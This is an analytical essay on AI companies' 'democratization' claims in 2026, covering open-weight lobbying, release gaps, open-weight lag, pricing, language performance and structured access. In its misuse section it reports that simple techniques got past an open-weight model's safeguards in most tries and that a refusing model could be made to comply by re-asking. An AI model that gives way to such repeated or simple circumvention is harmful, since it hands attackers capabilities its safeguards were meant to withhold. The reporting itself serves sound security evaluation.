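The signatories ask policymakers to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. Expanding access to computing power would probably mean spending public money on chips or cloud services, which several signatories sell. The signatories also ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", but they don't explain what would make a restriction premature or promise to release any models themselves.

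One passage defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains a second model to answer similarly. The second model can gain much of the first one's ability for far less than it would cost to train from scratch. Developers can distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but they can also distill a rival's model by buying access through an API.

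The signatories describe distillation as part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, but want targeted rules rather than sweeping restrictions. That leaves open what the law should forbid. A broad ban could stop ordinary research, while a narrow one could let a rival copy an expensive model cheaply. In a trade-off similar to the one in patent law, copying spreads model capability quickly but may make companies less willing to pay for the next advance.

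### What the signatories sell

Economists call two products complements when people use them together, as they do cars and fuel. If cars become cheaper, people buy more fuel. Similarly, free models increase demand for the products that many of the signatories sell.

| Signatories | What they offer | How open-weight models help them |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Dell | Chips and servers | A free model still needs hardware |
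| Microsoft and, later, Amazon | Cloud computing, among other things | Customers rent servers to run the models |
| Replit, ServiceNow | Software that uses AI models | Their costs fall and they depend less on one supplier |
| Mistral, Arcee AI, Meta | Open-weight models, alongside other products | They can continue to release them |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Investment in start-ups | Start-ups can build products without training a model |
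| The Linux Foundation, Mozilla | Open-source software, as nonprofits | Openness is part of their mission |
| OpenAI and Google, which joined later | Mostly closed models | The benefit is much less clear |

The letter had 77 signatories by July 27, according to PPC Land. By August 3, the copy on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270. They include OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

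Axios observed that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. This holds for most companies in the table but not for OpenAI and Google, since free models compete with the closed ones they sell. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that OpenAI may worry about the government deciding which models companies can offer. The administration had effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market in June. But by that reasoning, Anthropic had the strongest motive to sign. OpenAI may also have signed because the letter does not commit it to opening anything.

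### The case for restriction

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27 in a post that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He agreed that open weights expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses.

Amodei disagreed about security. He thought it at least as likely that wide access would help attackers more than defenders, and gave biology as his main example. A capable enough model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while protecting a population would take years even if everything went well. He wanted tests before release to settle the question.

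Amodei asked the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, and China makes relatively few advanced chips, so he argued that China could not build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Distillation weakens chip controls because it lets Chinese laboratories do more with the chips they have.

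Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells closed models and Kimi K3 offers customers a cheaper alternative. Amodei opposed a ban while acknowledging that it would shield American companies from competition, which is evidence against some observers' accusation that Anthropic wanted one to protect its business. His three proposals fit Anthropic's interests better than his opposition to the ban does. Chip controls and limits on distillation would weaken its Chinese rivals, and mandatory testing could be hardest on developers of open-weight models, who cannot withdraw a model if a danger appears later. However, he would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Nvidia has the opposite interest on exports because it sells the chips.

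Chip controls also affect access outside China. Anyone with suitable hardware can use Kimi K3, including a start-up in Kenya or a university in Peru. If the controls prevented its successor, those users would miss out on a free model. Amodei could reasonably reply that preventing an authoritarian government from gaining military superiority justifies that loss. He would then be defending the policy on security grounds, and a reader should judge it on those grounds.

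The day after Amodei's post, employees of frontier AI companies published another letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They worried that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress would then outrun society's ability to understand or control the results. They wanted the means to slow development if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

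Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Amodei also signed, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). In a supportive statement quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI's advance.

OpenAI backed both efforts within about a week. A company can, without contradiction, want people to have today's models and want governments to be able to slow the development of stronger ones. The two aims would conflict if an open-weight model reached the frontier, because thousands of people would have copies and governments could not easily control how they developed it further.

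Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that the letters point toward the same arrangement, in which AI spreads through the economy while a few companies build the most advanced systems and help write the rules for them. The risk is plausible because a slowdown could protect companies that are already ahead. But a slowdown could also delay new products at companies that are preparing to go public, and some of the employees who signed probably own shares. The employees' interests do not clearly favor a slowdown, so their warning deserves somewhat more weight than Nvidia's praise of open models. However, they risked little by signing, because they asked for preparations and not for a limit on their own work.

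### Two meanings of "democratic AI"

Supporters of open weights use "democratization" to mean wide access. Altman's "democratic AI", which he was still promoting in July 2026, instead means AI led by democratic countries. He argues that otherwise authoritarian governments will use AI to strengthen their power. He made this argument most fully in the *Washington Post* in 2024 and has since repeated it to Congress, according to Stan.

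The two meanings can support opposite policies. Kimi K3 gave people around the world a model close to the frontier, which made AI more democratic in the sense of access. It also helped a company from an authoritarian state catch up with American ones, which made AI less democratic in Altman's sense. Banning its use in the United States would have partly reversed both effects. A reader can usually tell which meaning a company intends by replacing "democratic" with "widely available" or "led by democracies" and seeing which makes sense.

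Even people who agree that democracies should lead disagree about how. Amodei shares Altman's fear of authoritarian governments and concludes that the United States should tighten chip controls. The signatories of the open-weights letter conclude that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies also argue that 50 different sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage. Since the fear of falling behind can be used to support such different requests, it is not much evidence for any one of them, and a company still has to show that the policy it wants would help.

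OpenAI combined arguments about national leadership and access in a March 2025 submission to the White House on the government's planned AI strategy. It asked the government to protect American models' ability to learn from copyrighted material, which it called a "freedom to learn", and warned that the country could otherwise lose its lead to China. In American law, the dispute is largely about fair use, which allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission or payment.

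The phrase "freedom to learn" covers both a person's freedom to learn from AI and a company's freedom to train AI on other people's work. The second may help the first if it makes AI better or cheaper, but writers and artists bear the cost if companies use their work without paying. A company that wants its models to learn from other people's books should also explain why rivals should not train on its models' answers, a practice called distillation. It might point out that a customer who distills a model can break a contract, while someone who reads a public web page usually hasn't signed one. That legal distinction is reasonable, but it has little to do with how widely people can learn.

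### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was 22 percent more than in the second quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

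Meta spent $7.1 million on lobbying in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), $5.99 million in the second, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and $5.9 million in the third, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Over those nine months, it spent about as much as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia combined. Much of this money had nothing to do with democratization claims. Meta's lobbyists also worked on child safety and privacy, for example, and OpenAI's on copyright and cybersecurity. The totals measure how much effort companies put into lobbying, but not which arguments they used.

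Companies and their leaders also gave money to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports that AI companies and leading figures gave more than $180 million to super PACs and related groups. This second figure measures donations to the groups, not their spending on races.

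The money came mainly through two opposing networks. One of them, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm that signed the open-weights letter, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Its stated mission includes opposing policies that "make it harder to bring AI's benefits into the world", as quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). This is a loose democratization claim because it promises benefits without specifying who will receive them.

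Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation in February, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred a nonprofit linked to Public First from spending the company's money on elections, although Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network. The restriction may matter less than it seems, since Anthropic's money can cover other expenses and free other donors' money for elections.

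The networks' largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence of what voters thought about regulation. In the closest races in November, most Republicans supported by either side lost.

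Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the networks' television and online advertisements largely avoided AI. Leading the Future's strategists would presumably have used the promise of shared benefits more if they had thought it would win votes. Some of the industry's own workers were not persuaded either. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

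### Weighing an interested argument

A company's praise for a policy is weaker evidence when the company would profit from it. Suppose a reader thinks a policy is equally likely to widen access or not. A company that would profit from the policy might praise it 95 times out of 100 if it would widen access and 90 times out of 100 if it would not. That praise should raise the reader's estimate that the policy will widen access from 50 percent to only about 51 percent. If an independent expert would endorse the policy 80 times out of 100 in the first case and 20 in the second, the expert's endorsement should raise the estimate from 50 percent to 80 percent.

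Statements against a company's interest deserve extra weight for the same reason. Amodei had little commercial reason to agree that open-weight models expand access and strengthen competition, so his agreement is better evidence than Nvidia's.

Readers don't have to trust a company to judge its argument if they can check each step. Nvidia would profit from the spread of open-weight models, but it is still true that a business with its own copy of a model can change cloud providers. A company with a stake in the outcome is more likely to mislead by omission than by false claims, so readers should check the facts it gives and then look for what it leaves out, such as harms to other people.

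Four questions help assess a policy that a company requests in the name of democratization. Would the policy widen access, compared with what would happen without it? Who would gain that access? Who would bear the burden? Does the company accept the same openness in its own most profitable product? The table applies these questions to four requests.

| Request | Who might gain access? | Who might bear the cost? | Is the company as open itself? |
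|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and others: avoid restricting open-weight models | Organizations that can run them, and their customers | Sellers of closed models, and victims of misuse if attackers gain more than defenders | Nvidia keeps the designs of its leading chips to itself |
| Anthropic: keep advanced chips out of China | Few people, since the aim is security | Chinese developers, chip sellers and users of free Chinese models | No, but the request does not rest on openness |
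| OpenAI: let models learn from copyrighted work | AI developers, and users if prices fall | Writers, artists and publishers | OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models closed |
| Leading the Future: override state AI laws | People in states whose rules would have delayed a product | People whom stricter state laws would have protected | It sells no product, but OpenAI's president is a major donor |

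Asking whether a company is open with its own product tests the company's consistency, not whether the policy it supports is good. Nvidia could be right about open models while keeping its chip designs secret. But the answer helps a reader interpret the company's general praise of openness. A company that supports openness only in products other companies sell probably values it mainly as a way to lower the prices of those products.

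Companies could make their arguments more credible by stating in advance what evidence would change their minds. The signatories of the open-weights letter could describe a test result that would justify restricting a model, such as a large increase in a novice's ability to make a biological weapon. Amodei came closer by proposing that testing settle the dispute, but he did not specify what result would show that an open-weight model is safe enough to release.

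## How much of the best AI can the public obtain, and at what price?

AI companies decide when to release a model, who may use it and what it costs. They have little influence over the schools, courts and roads that affect what people achieve with their products, so supply is the part of a democratization claim for which they are most directly responsible.

Four indicators cover most of what the public can obtain and at what price. The release gap is the time between a company developing a capability and the public being able to use it. Open-weight lag is the time by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed ones. Price includes both what a fixed level of capability costs and what the best model on sale costs. Usability is whether a system works well in a person's language and is available in their country.

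All four measure access, so they can refute a claim that everyone has the best AI but can't prove a claim about capability.

### The release gap

In early 2026 Anthropic built a model called Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, a post by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), calls it the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic's staff could use an early version from February 24, according to the company's *System Card* (2026).

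On April 7, Anthropic announced the model but did not offer it to the public. It gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries.

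The public got its first model of this class, Claude Fable 5, on June 9. Anthropic had at first considered such a model too dangerous to release, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. The public version came with safeguards that stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The release gap for most kinds of work was therefore 105 days, and selected organizations had the model for the last 63.

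For advanced cybersecurity and some biological research, the gap remains. Anthropic now sells the same underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has the safeguards, but only organizations Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos. The latest pair came out on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On one scientific research benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, so most users lose very little, but a security researcher without Anthropic's approval can't use the abilities that matter most for the job. A single release date for "the model" would hide this difference, so it makes sense to record the gap separately for each ability.

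| Model capability | First known use | Public access | Release gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class, most work | February 24 (staff) | June 9, as Fable 5 | 105 days |
| Mythos-class, advanced cybersecurity | February 24 (staff) | Vetted organizations only | 284 days by December 5, and growing |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | September 30 (partners) | October 13 | At least 13 days |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | October 6 or earlier (staff) | None at the time | Unknown |

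The Gemini dates come from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That gap is a minimum because Google's staff presumably had the model before its partners did.

OpenAI's mathematics model is harder to classify because mathematicians could read its results but could not give it problems of their own. On October 6, the company posted 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. If the public still had no model as good on December 5, it was at least 60 days behind OpenAI.

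Companies control most of the evidence for this indicator, because outsiders rarely know when a model first worked. A company that reveals nothing about internal use will seem to have no gap. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a date that makes its gap look longer. Other companies could publish the same kind of date whenever they release a model.

A government can also interrupt public access. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). For 19 days, the withdrawal reopened the gap between Anthropic's best models and those the public could use.

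### Open-weight lag

Once people have downloaded a model, no company or government can withdraw it. Open-weight lag therefore shows how far the best AI that the public can keep is behind the best AI overall.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates the lag between open-weight and closed models from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into one score. An open-weight model's lag is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

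Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears, so one model's lag at release isn't comparable with another's a month after release. Lag at release shows no steady trend. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

The research group Epoch AI found a longer lag for open-weight models in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated it at six to seven months. Epoch AI also combines many tests into an index, and the scores here come from a version that includes only cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart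 warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

The two estimates probably differ in large part because they cover different subjects. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026, which is closer to Raschka's figure. The dates also matter, because Barry made his estimate before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

The two methods also define the frontier differently. Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use, while Epoch AI's comparison included Mythos Preview, which was available only to selected organizations. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic's staff had Fable 5.1 for six weeks before its release, for example, they would have been about four and a half months ahead of people who rely on open weights, rather than three.

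The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cybersecurity tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month estimate comes from 70 separate tasks that each test a particular skill, and the seven-month estimate from simulated attacks on a computer network, in which a model has to plan and carry out many steps in a row. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

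AISI later tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulations, where it performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Kimi's weights came out in November, which again suggests a lag of about five months in cybersecurity.

Scores on well-known tests may overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers can tune a model to a test they can see. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and building data tools. Mantell and Stewart report that the best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks like coding, while open-weight models struggled even with those. Three months therefore probably underestimates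 the lag in practical usefulness.

The lag is also a poor measure of who can run the model. Stable Diffusion ran on an ordinary home computer in 2022, but few people own hardware that could run the largest language models of 2026. Most people who want to use one have to rent a server or pay a company that hosts it.

### The falling and rising price of AI

Developers who build on a model usually pay by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter on average than an English word. Companies charge separately for input, which the model reads, and output, which it writes. The table shows the cost of a job with 1 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens.

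| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, Anthropic's best public model in May 2026 | $5 / $25 | $10 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | $10 / $50 | $20 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | $2 / $10 | $4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | $8 / $40 | $16 |

The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus, which gives the Opus price. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 kept the June price. The Kimi price comes from Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

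In May, the job cost $10 with Anthropic's best public model. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro could do it for $4, and it scored higher on Raschka's index than any model the public had in May. The price of a fixed level of model capability had therefore fallen by at least 60 percent. But the price of doing the job with Anthropic's best public model had risen by 60 percent, to $16. A company could cite the fall to argue that AI was becoming more accessible, and a critic could cite the rise to argue the opposite.

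This example assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, but one model may need far more than another to finish the same job, so prices per token can mislead. AISI avoided this problem by comparing the cost per completed task, using cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, cost $12.50 per task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released about five months later, cost $0.28, or about 98 percent less. The gap was smaller between Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and GLM-5.2, at $6.12. These comparisons use advertised prices, and they don't measure the cost of harder work because they exclude any task that either model sometimes failed.

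Which price matters depends on what a person needs. Last year's model can write a tenant a clear letter to a landlord, so the tenant benefits as the price of that fixed ability falls. If the dispute goes to court and the landlord uses the best model on sale, the tenant may need that model too. Falling prices for older abilities are good evidence that more people can do a particular thing, but weaker evidence that poorer people are catching up with richer people.

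### Free plans and subscriptions

Most people use a chatbot through a free plan or a monthly subscription, which may not include the same models. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported that Anthropic would include Fable 5 in its paid plans until June 22 and then charge subscribers extra for it. Anthropic planned to return the model to the plans once it had enough capacity. The Decoder reported that requests to the new models also counted double toward a subscriber's usage limit. A subscriber paying the same monthly price could therefore get less use of the best model, and people on the free plan had no access to it.

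A company can truthfully advertise free AI for everyone even if its free model is a year behind its best one. A researcher could measure this gap with Raschka's method by recording which model free users get, finding the first day a public model performed that well, and counting the days since. The researcher would also need to record how many requests those users get, because ten requests a day to an excellent model may be worth less than unlimited requests to a good one.

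The same subscription price takes a much larger share of income in poor countries than in rich ones. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Plus in 2023 at $20 a month. According to World Bank figures for 2024, national income per person was roughly $7,000 a month in the United States and $175 in Kenya. The plan would cost 0.3 percent of that income in the United States and 11 percent in Kenya. ChatGPT Pro, which OpenAI launched in December 2024 at $200 a month, would cost about 3 percent in the United States and 114 percent in Kenya. These averages make the plans look more affordable than they are for most people, because national income includes company profits and a minority earns far more than everyone else.

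A useful benchmark for AI prices is the target set by the Broadband Commission, a United Nations body, that basic broadband should cost less than 2 percent of monthly national income per person. A $20 monthly AI plan is well below that level in the United States and far above it in Kenya. Companies can charge less in poorer countries, as OpenAI did in August 2025 when it introduced a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, in India. It cost 399 rupees a month, which at the time was slightly less than $5 and about 2 percent of average monthly income there. But a cheaper plan usually includes less, so a fair comparison must also account for which model it offers and how much use it allows.

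### Languages and countries

People may also get a worse product for the same money because of the language they speak. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave results for a multiple-choice exam, covering many subjects, that the company had translated into 26 languages. GPT-4 scored 85.5 percent in English and 62 percent in Telugu, an Indian language with more than 80 million speakers. In its GPT-5 system card (2025), OpenAI reported scores of about 90 percent in most of the languages it tested and about 80 percent in Yoruba, which is spoken mainly in Nigeria.

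Between the GPT-4 and GPT-5 reports, the gap in exam accuracy between the best and worst languages shrank from more than 20 percentage points to about 10, although the reports cover different sets of languages. The ratio of errors, which is probably the better measure for someone who relies on the answers, improved less. GPT-4 made 2.6 times as many mistakes in Telugu as in English, and GPT-5 still made about twice as many in Yoruba as in most other languages. Neither measure covers writing or knowledge of local law, which matter more to a tenant in Lagos than exam questions do.

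Some people can't use the services at all. In 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its products in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and China alone has about one-sixth of the world's people. A claim about "everyone" overstates access by the number of people it leaves out, even though a company shouldn't be blamed for obeying sanctions. The harm to those people depends on what else they can use. China has strong models of its own, and anyone with suitable hardware can run Kimi K3.1 Pro wherever they live.

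Selective programs can be even narrower. Project Glasswing's expansion reached more than fifteen countries, which leaves out most of the world. When the US government lifted its export controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic restored access for "a set of US organizations", according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### The misuse case for limited access

The argument for limiting access is that a tool that helps most people may let a few do great harm. Seger and colleagues give the example of a medical tool that could also find poisons. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers let people use a model without giving them a copy. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and can control who uses it, and for what, by vetting users, monitoring requests and closing accounts. It can also stop users from altering the model or reproducing it without the safeguards.

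Shevlane doubts that a developer can publish a model and hold back only the dangerous part. Researchers at Microsoft tried something similar with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They published the model but left out the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The chatbot was useless without that code, but people who found a substitute online could run it in full.

Recent tests support the claim that safeguards on open-weight models are weak. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulations, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, so it has an interest in that result. But AISI, which sells no models, had also found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of earlier open-weight models. When DeepSeek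 V4-Pro refused a task, AISI could usually get it to comply by asking again a few times.

Limiting access to one company's model can give defenders a temporary head start over attackers. Members of Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Anthropic's researchers concluded in September that an open-weight model with similarly strong abilities had arrived, so the head start lasted about five months. Its value depends on how many of the flaws people fixed in that time.

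The head start may get shorter as training gets cheaper. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a given level will fall about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, someone in 2029 could match the best models of 2024 for the price of a family car. Kembery acknowledges that such projections are uncertain, but the expected fall in cost is a reason to treat a restriction as a delay and to plan for its end.

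### The case against gatekeepers

Limited access gives power to whoever grants it. A company that can approve one security firm and refuse another affects which of them succeeds, and it may have a commercial interest in the choice. Kembery raises a related concern that governments could entrench some groups and their values by regulating too much.

One of Shevlane's two replies to this objection is that companies need not make the decisions alone, because governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. That is a good answer in principle, but someone would still have to create such an arrangement. Anthropic vets applicants for its Mythos models itself.

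His other reply is that giving everyone a technology does not give everyone power, because each person can use it but has no say in how others do. He compares AI to handcuffs, which would benefit police officers most even if every shop sold them, because the law allows officers to make arrests. Similarly, an employee can't simply turn a surveillance system on the boss. These examples are more convincing for tools that depend on authority than for a tool that finds flaws in software, since a volunteer who maintains a small program needs nobody's permission to repair it. The reply also shows only that open release may fail to spread power, not that a private gatekeeper is acceptable.

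Defenders without access have a more immediate complaint, which is that attackers can use an open-weight model without safeguards, while a closed model may refuse to help defenders, as Hugging Face found in July. Many of Project Glasswing's launch partners were large companies. Small hospitals and local governments also run vulnerable software but are unlikely to have staff who could apply for a special program. Anthropic reduced the problem by including the Linux Foundation and donating $4 million to open-source security organizations, because repairs to shared software protect everyone who installs them.

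It is not yet clear whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. October 2026 brought so many disclosures of serious software flaws that people called it "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discussed it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. Lambert's best guess was that more people and money were also going into repairs. A rise in disclosures is consistent with both sides getting stronger, since defenders disclose the flaws they find and attackers generally don't. A count of successful attacks and an estimate of the damage would be more informative.

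### When a restriction breaks the promise

Whether a restriction breaks a promise depends first on what the company promised. Keeping Mythos from the public is compatible with Anthropic's mission to benefit humanity. OpenAI has not released one of its models, which is at least in tension with its principle that everyone should have access to AI, although its principles allow exceptions.

A promise means little if the company can make exceptions whenever it likes. Four checks can help separate a justified exception from a convenient one: whether the company states its reason, publishes the criteria for access, lets someone independent review its decisions, and sets an end date. The table applies these checks to Anthropic's Mythos models.

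| Check | What would satisfy it | Mythos models |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | A specific danger that accounts for everything the company withholds | Mostly met since June, when the public got the same model with safeguards |
| Public criteria | Applicants can tell in advance whether they qualify | Partly met, since security teams and life scientists can apply, but Anthropic chose the first partners |
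| Independent review | Someone outside the company can examine refusals and overturn them | Not met, since Anthropic runs the vetting |
| End date | A date or event that ends the restriction or forces a review | Not met, though Anthropic had "a goal of opening up more broadly" with Mythos 5 |

An assessor can also check whether the company's stated reason justifies how much it withholds. Anthropic feared misuse in cybersecurity, but in April it withheld the whole model, which it also called its best for general coding. Ordinary programmers went without it for 63 days because of a danger that had little to do with their work. Anthropic could reasonably reply that it needed this time to build safeguards that separated cybersecurity misuse from ordinary programming. It had those safeguards by June, and the case for withholding the model's other capabilities would have been much weaker after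 that.

Independent review is the hardest check to satisfy, because a reviewer has to understand the danger without revealing it, and few people outside the companies have the expertise. But a reviewer could examine a sample of refusals each year, rather than approve every applicant, to see whether the company had treated its competitors and critics like everyone else.

A fixed end date could also be dangerous if the risk remained when it arrived. A better rule might tie the end of a restriction to the open-weight lag. Once anyone can download a model with the same dangerous ability, keeping that ability from defenders protects far fewer people, so the company should have to lift the restriction or explain why it still helps. Under this rule, the abilities of Mythos 5 would have come up for review in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic might still have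 good reason to restrict Mythos 5.2, which scored 76.3 percent on a cybersecurity test where Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 percent, but it would have to justify restricting the newer model's additional abilities and could not rely on the reason it gave in April.

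## Who uses AI, and is the gap closing?

People can have access to a model and never use it. The best evidence on who uses AI comes from Microsoft's estimates for 147 economies, Anthropic's data on where people use Claude, and surveys. Use is rising almost everywhere. Some measures show the gap between rich and poor countries widening and others show it barely changing, but none shows it clearly closing.

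### How Microsoft estimates use

Windows computers send diagnostic data (telemetry) to Microsoft unless users opt out. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft uses these data to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. The estimate is the product of three quantities: the share of Microsoft's users who use AI, the share of the population with a desktop device, and a factor that accounts for phones.

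For the first quantity, Misra and colleagues count the Windows users who visit any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Microsoft's own Copilot. They leave out people with less than 90 minutes of activity a month, who may do most of their computing elsewhere. In some countries, especially in Europe, most users opt out of telemetry. Where the opt-in rate is below average, the researchers blend the country's figure with the global average. If the opt-in rate is half the average, they weight the two figures equally.

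For the second, they estimate the number of PCs and tablets per working-age person and convert it to a scale on which the country with the fewest devices gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. The minimum keeps the estimates for the poorest countries from falling almost to zero, but it is an assumption.

The phone adjustment uses each country's ratio of phone to desktop web traffic. Suppose 10 percent of people use AI on a computer, and phones produce 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers. The researchers assume that 15 percent use AI on a phone. To avoid counting people who do both twice, they subtract 10 percent of 15 percent, or 1.5 points, and arrive at 23.5 percent. The subtraction is correct only if computer users are no more likely than anyone else to use AI on a phone. They probably are more likely, which would make the total slightly too high.

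The estimate is least reliable for phone use, which matters most in poor countries, where many people have no computer. If people there mostly use an AI assistant inside a messaging app, web traffic will not show it. Telemetry is also sparse in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Countries with too little data share a regional average, so Nigeria, Ghana and Mali all have the same estimate, 8.71 percent.

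The method still has advantages. It records what people did instead of what they remember doing, and it includes the products of Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft also repeats it regularly, so the trends it shows are probably more reliable than the levels, as long as the errors stay about the same size.

### Four ways to compare North and South

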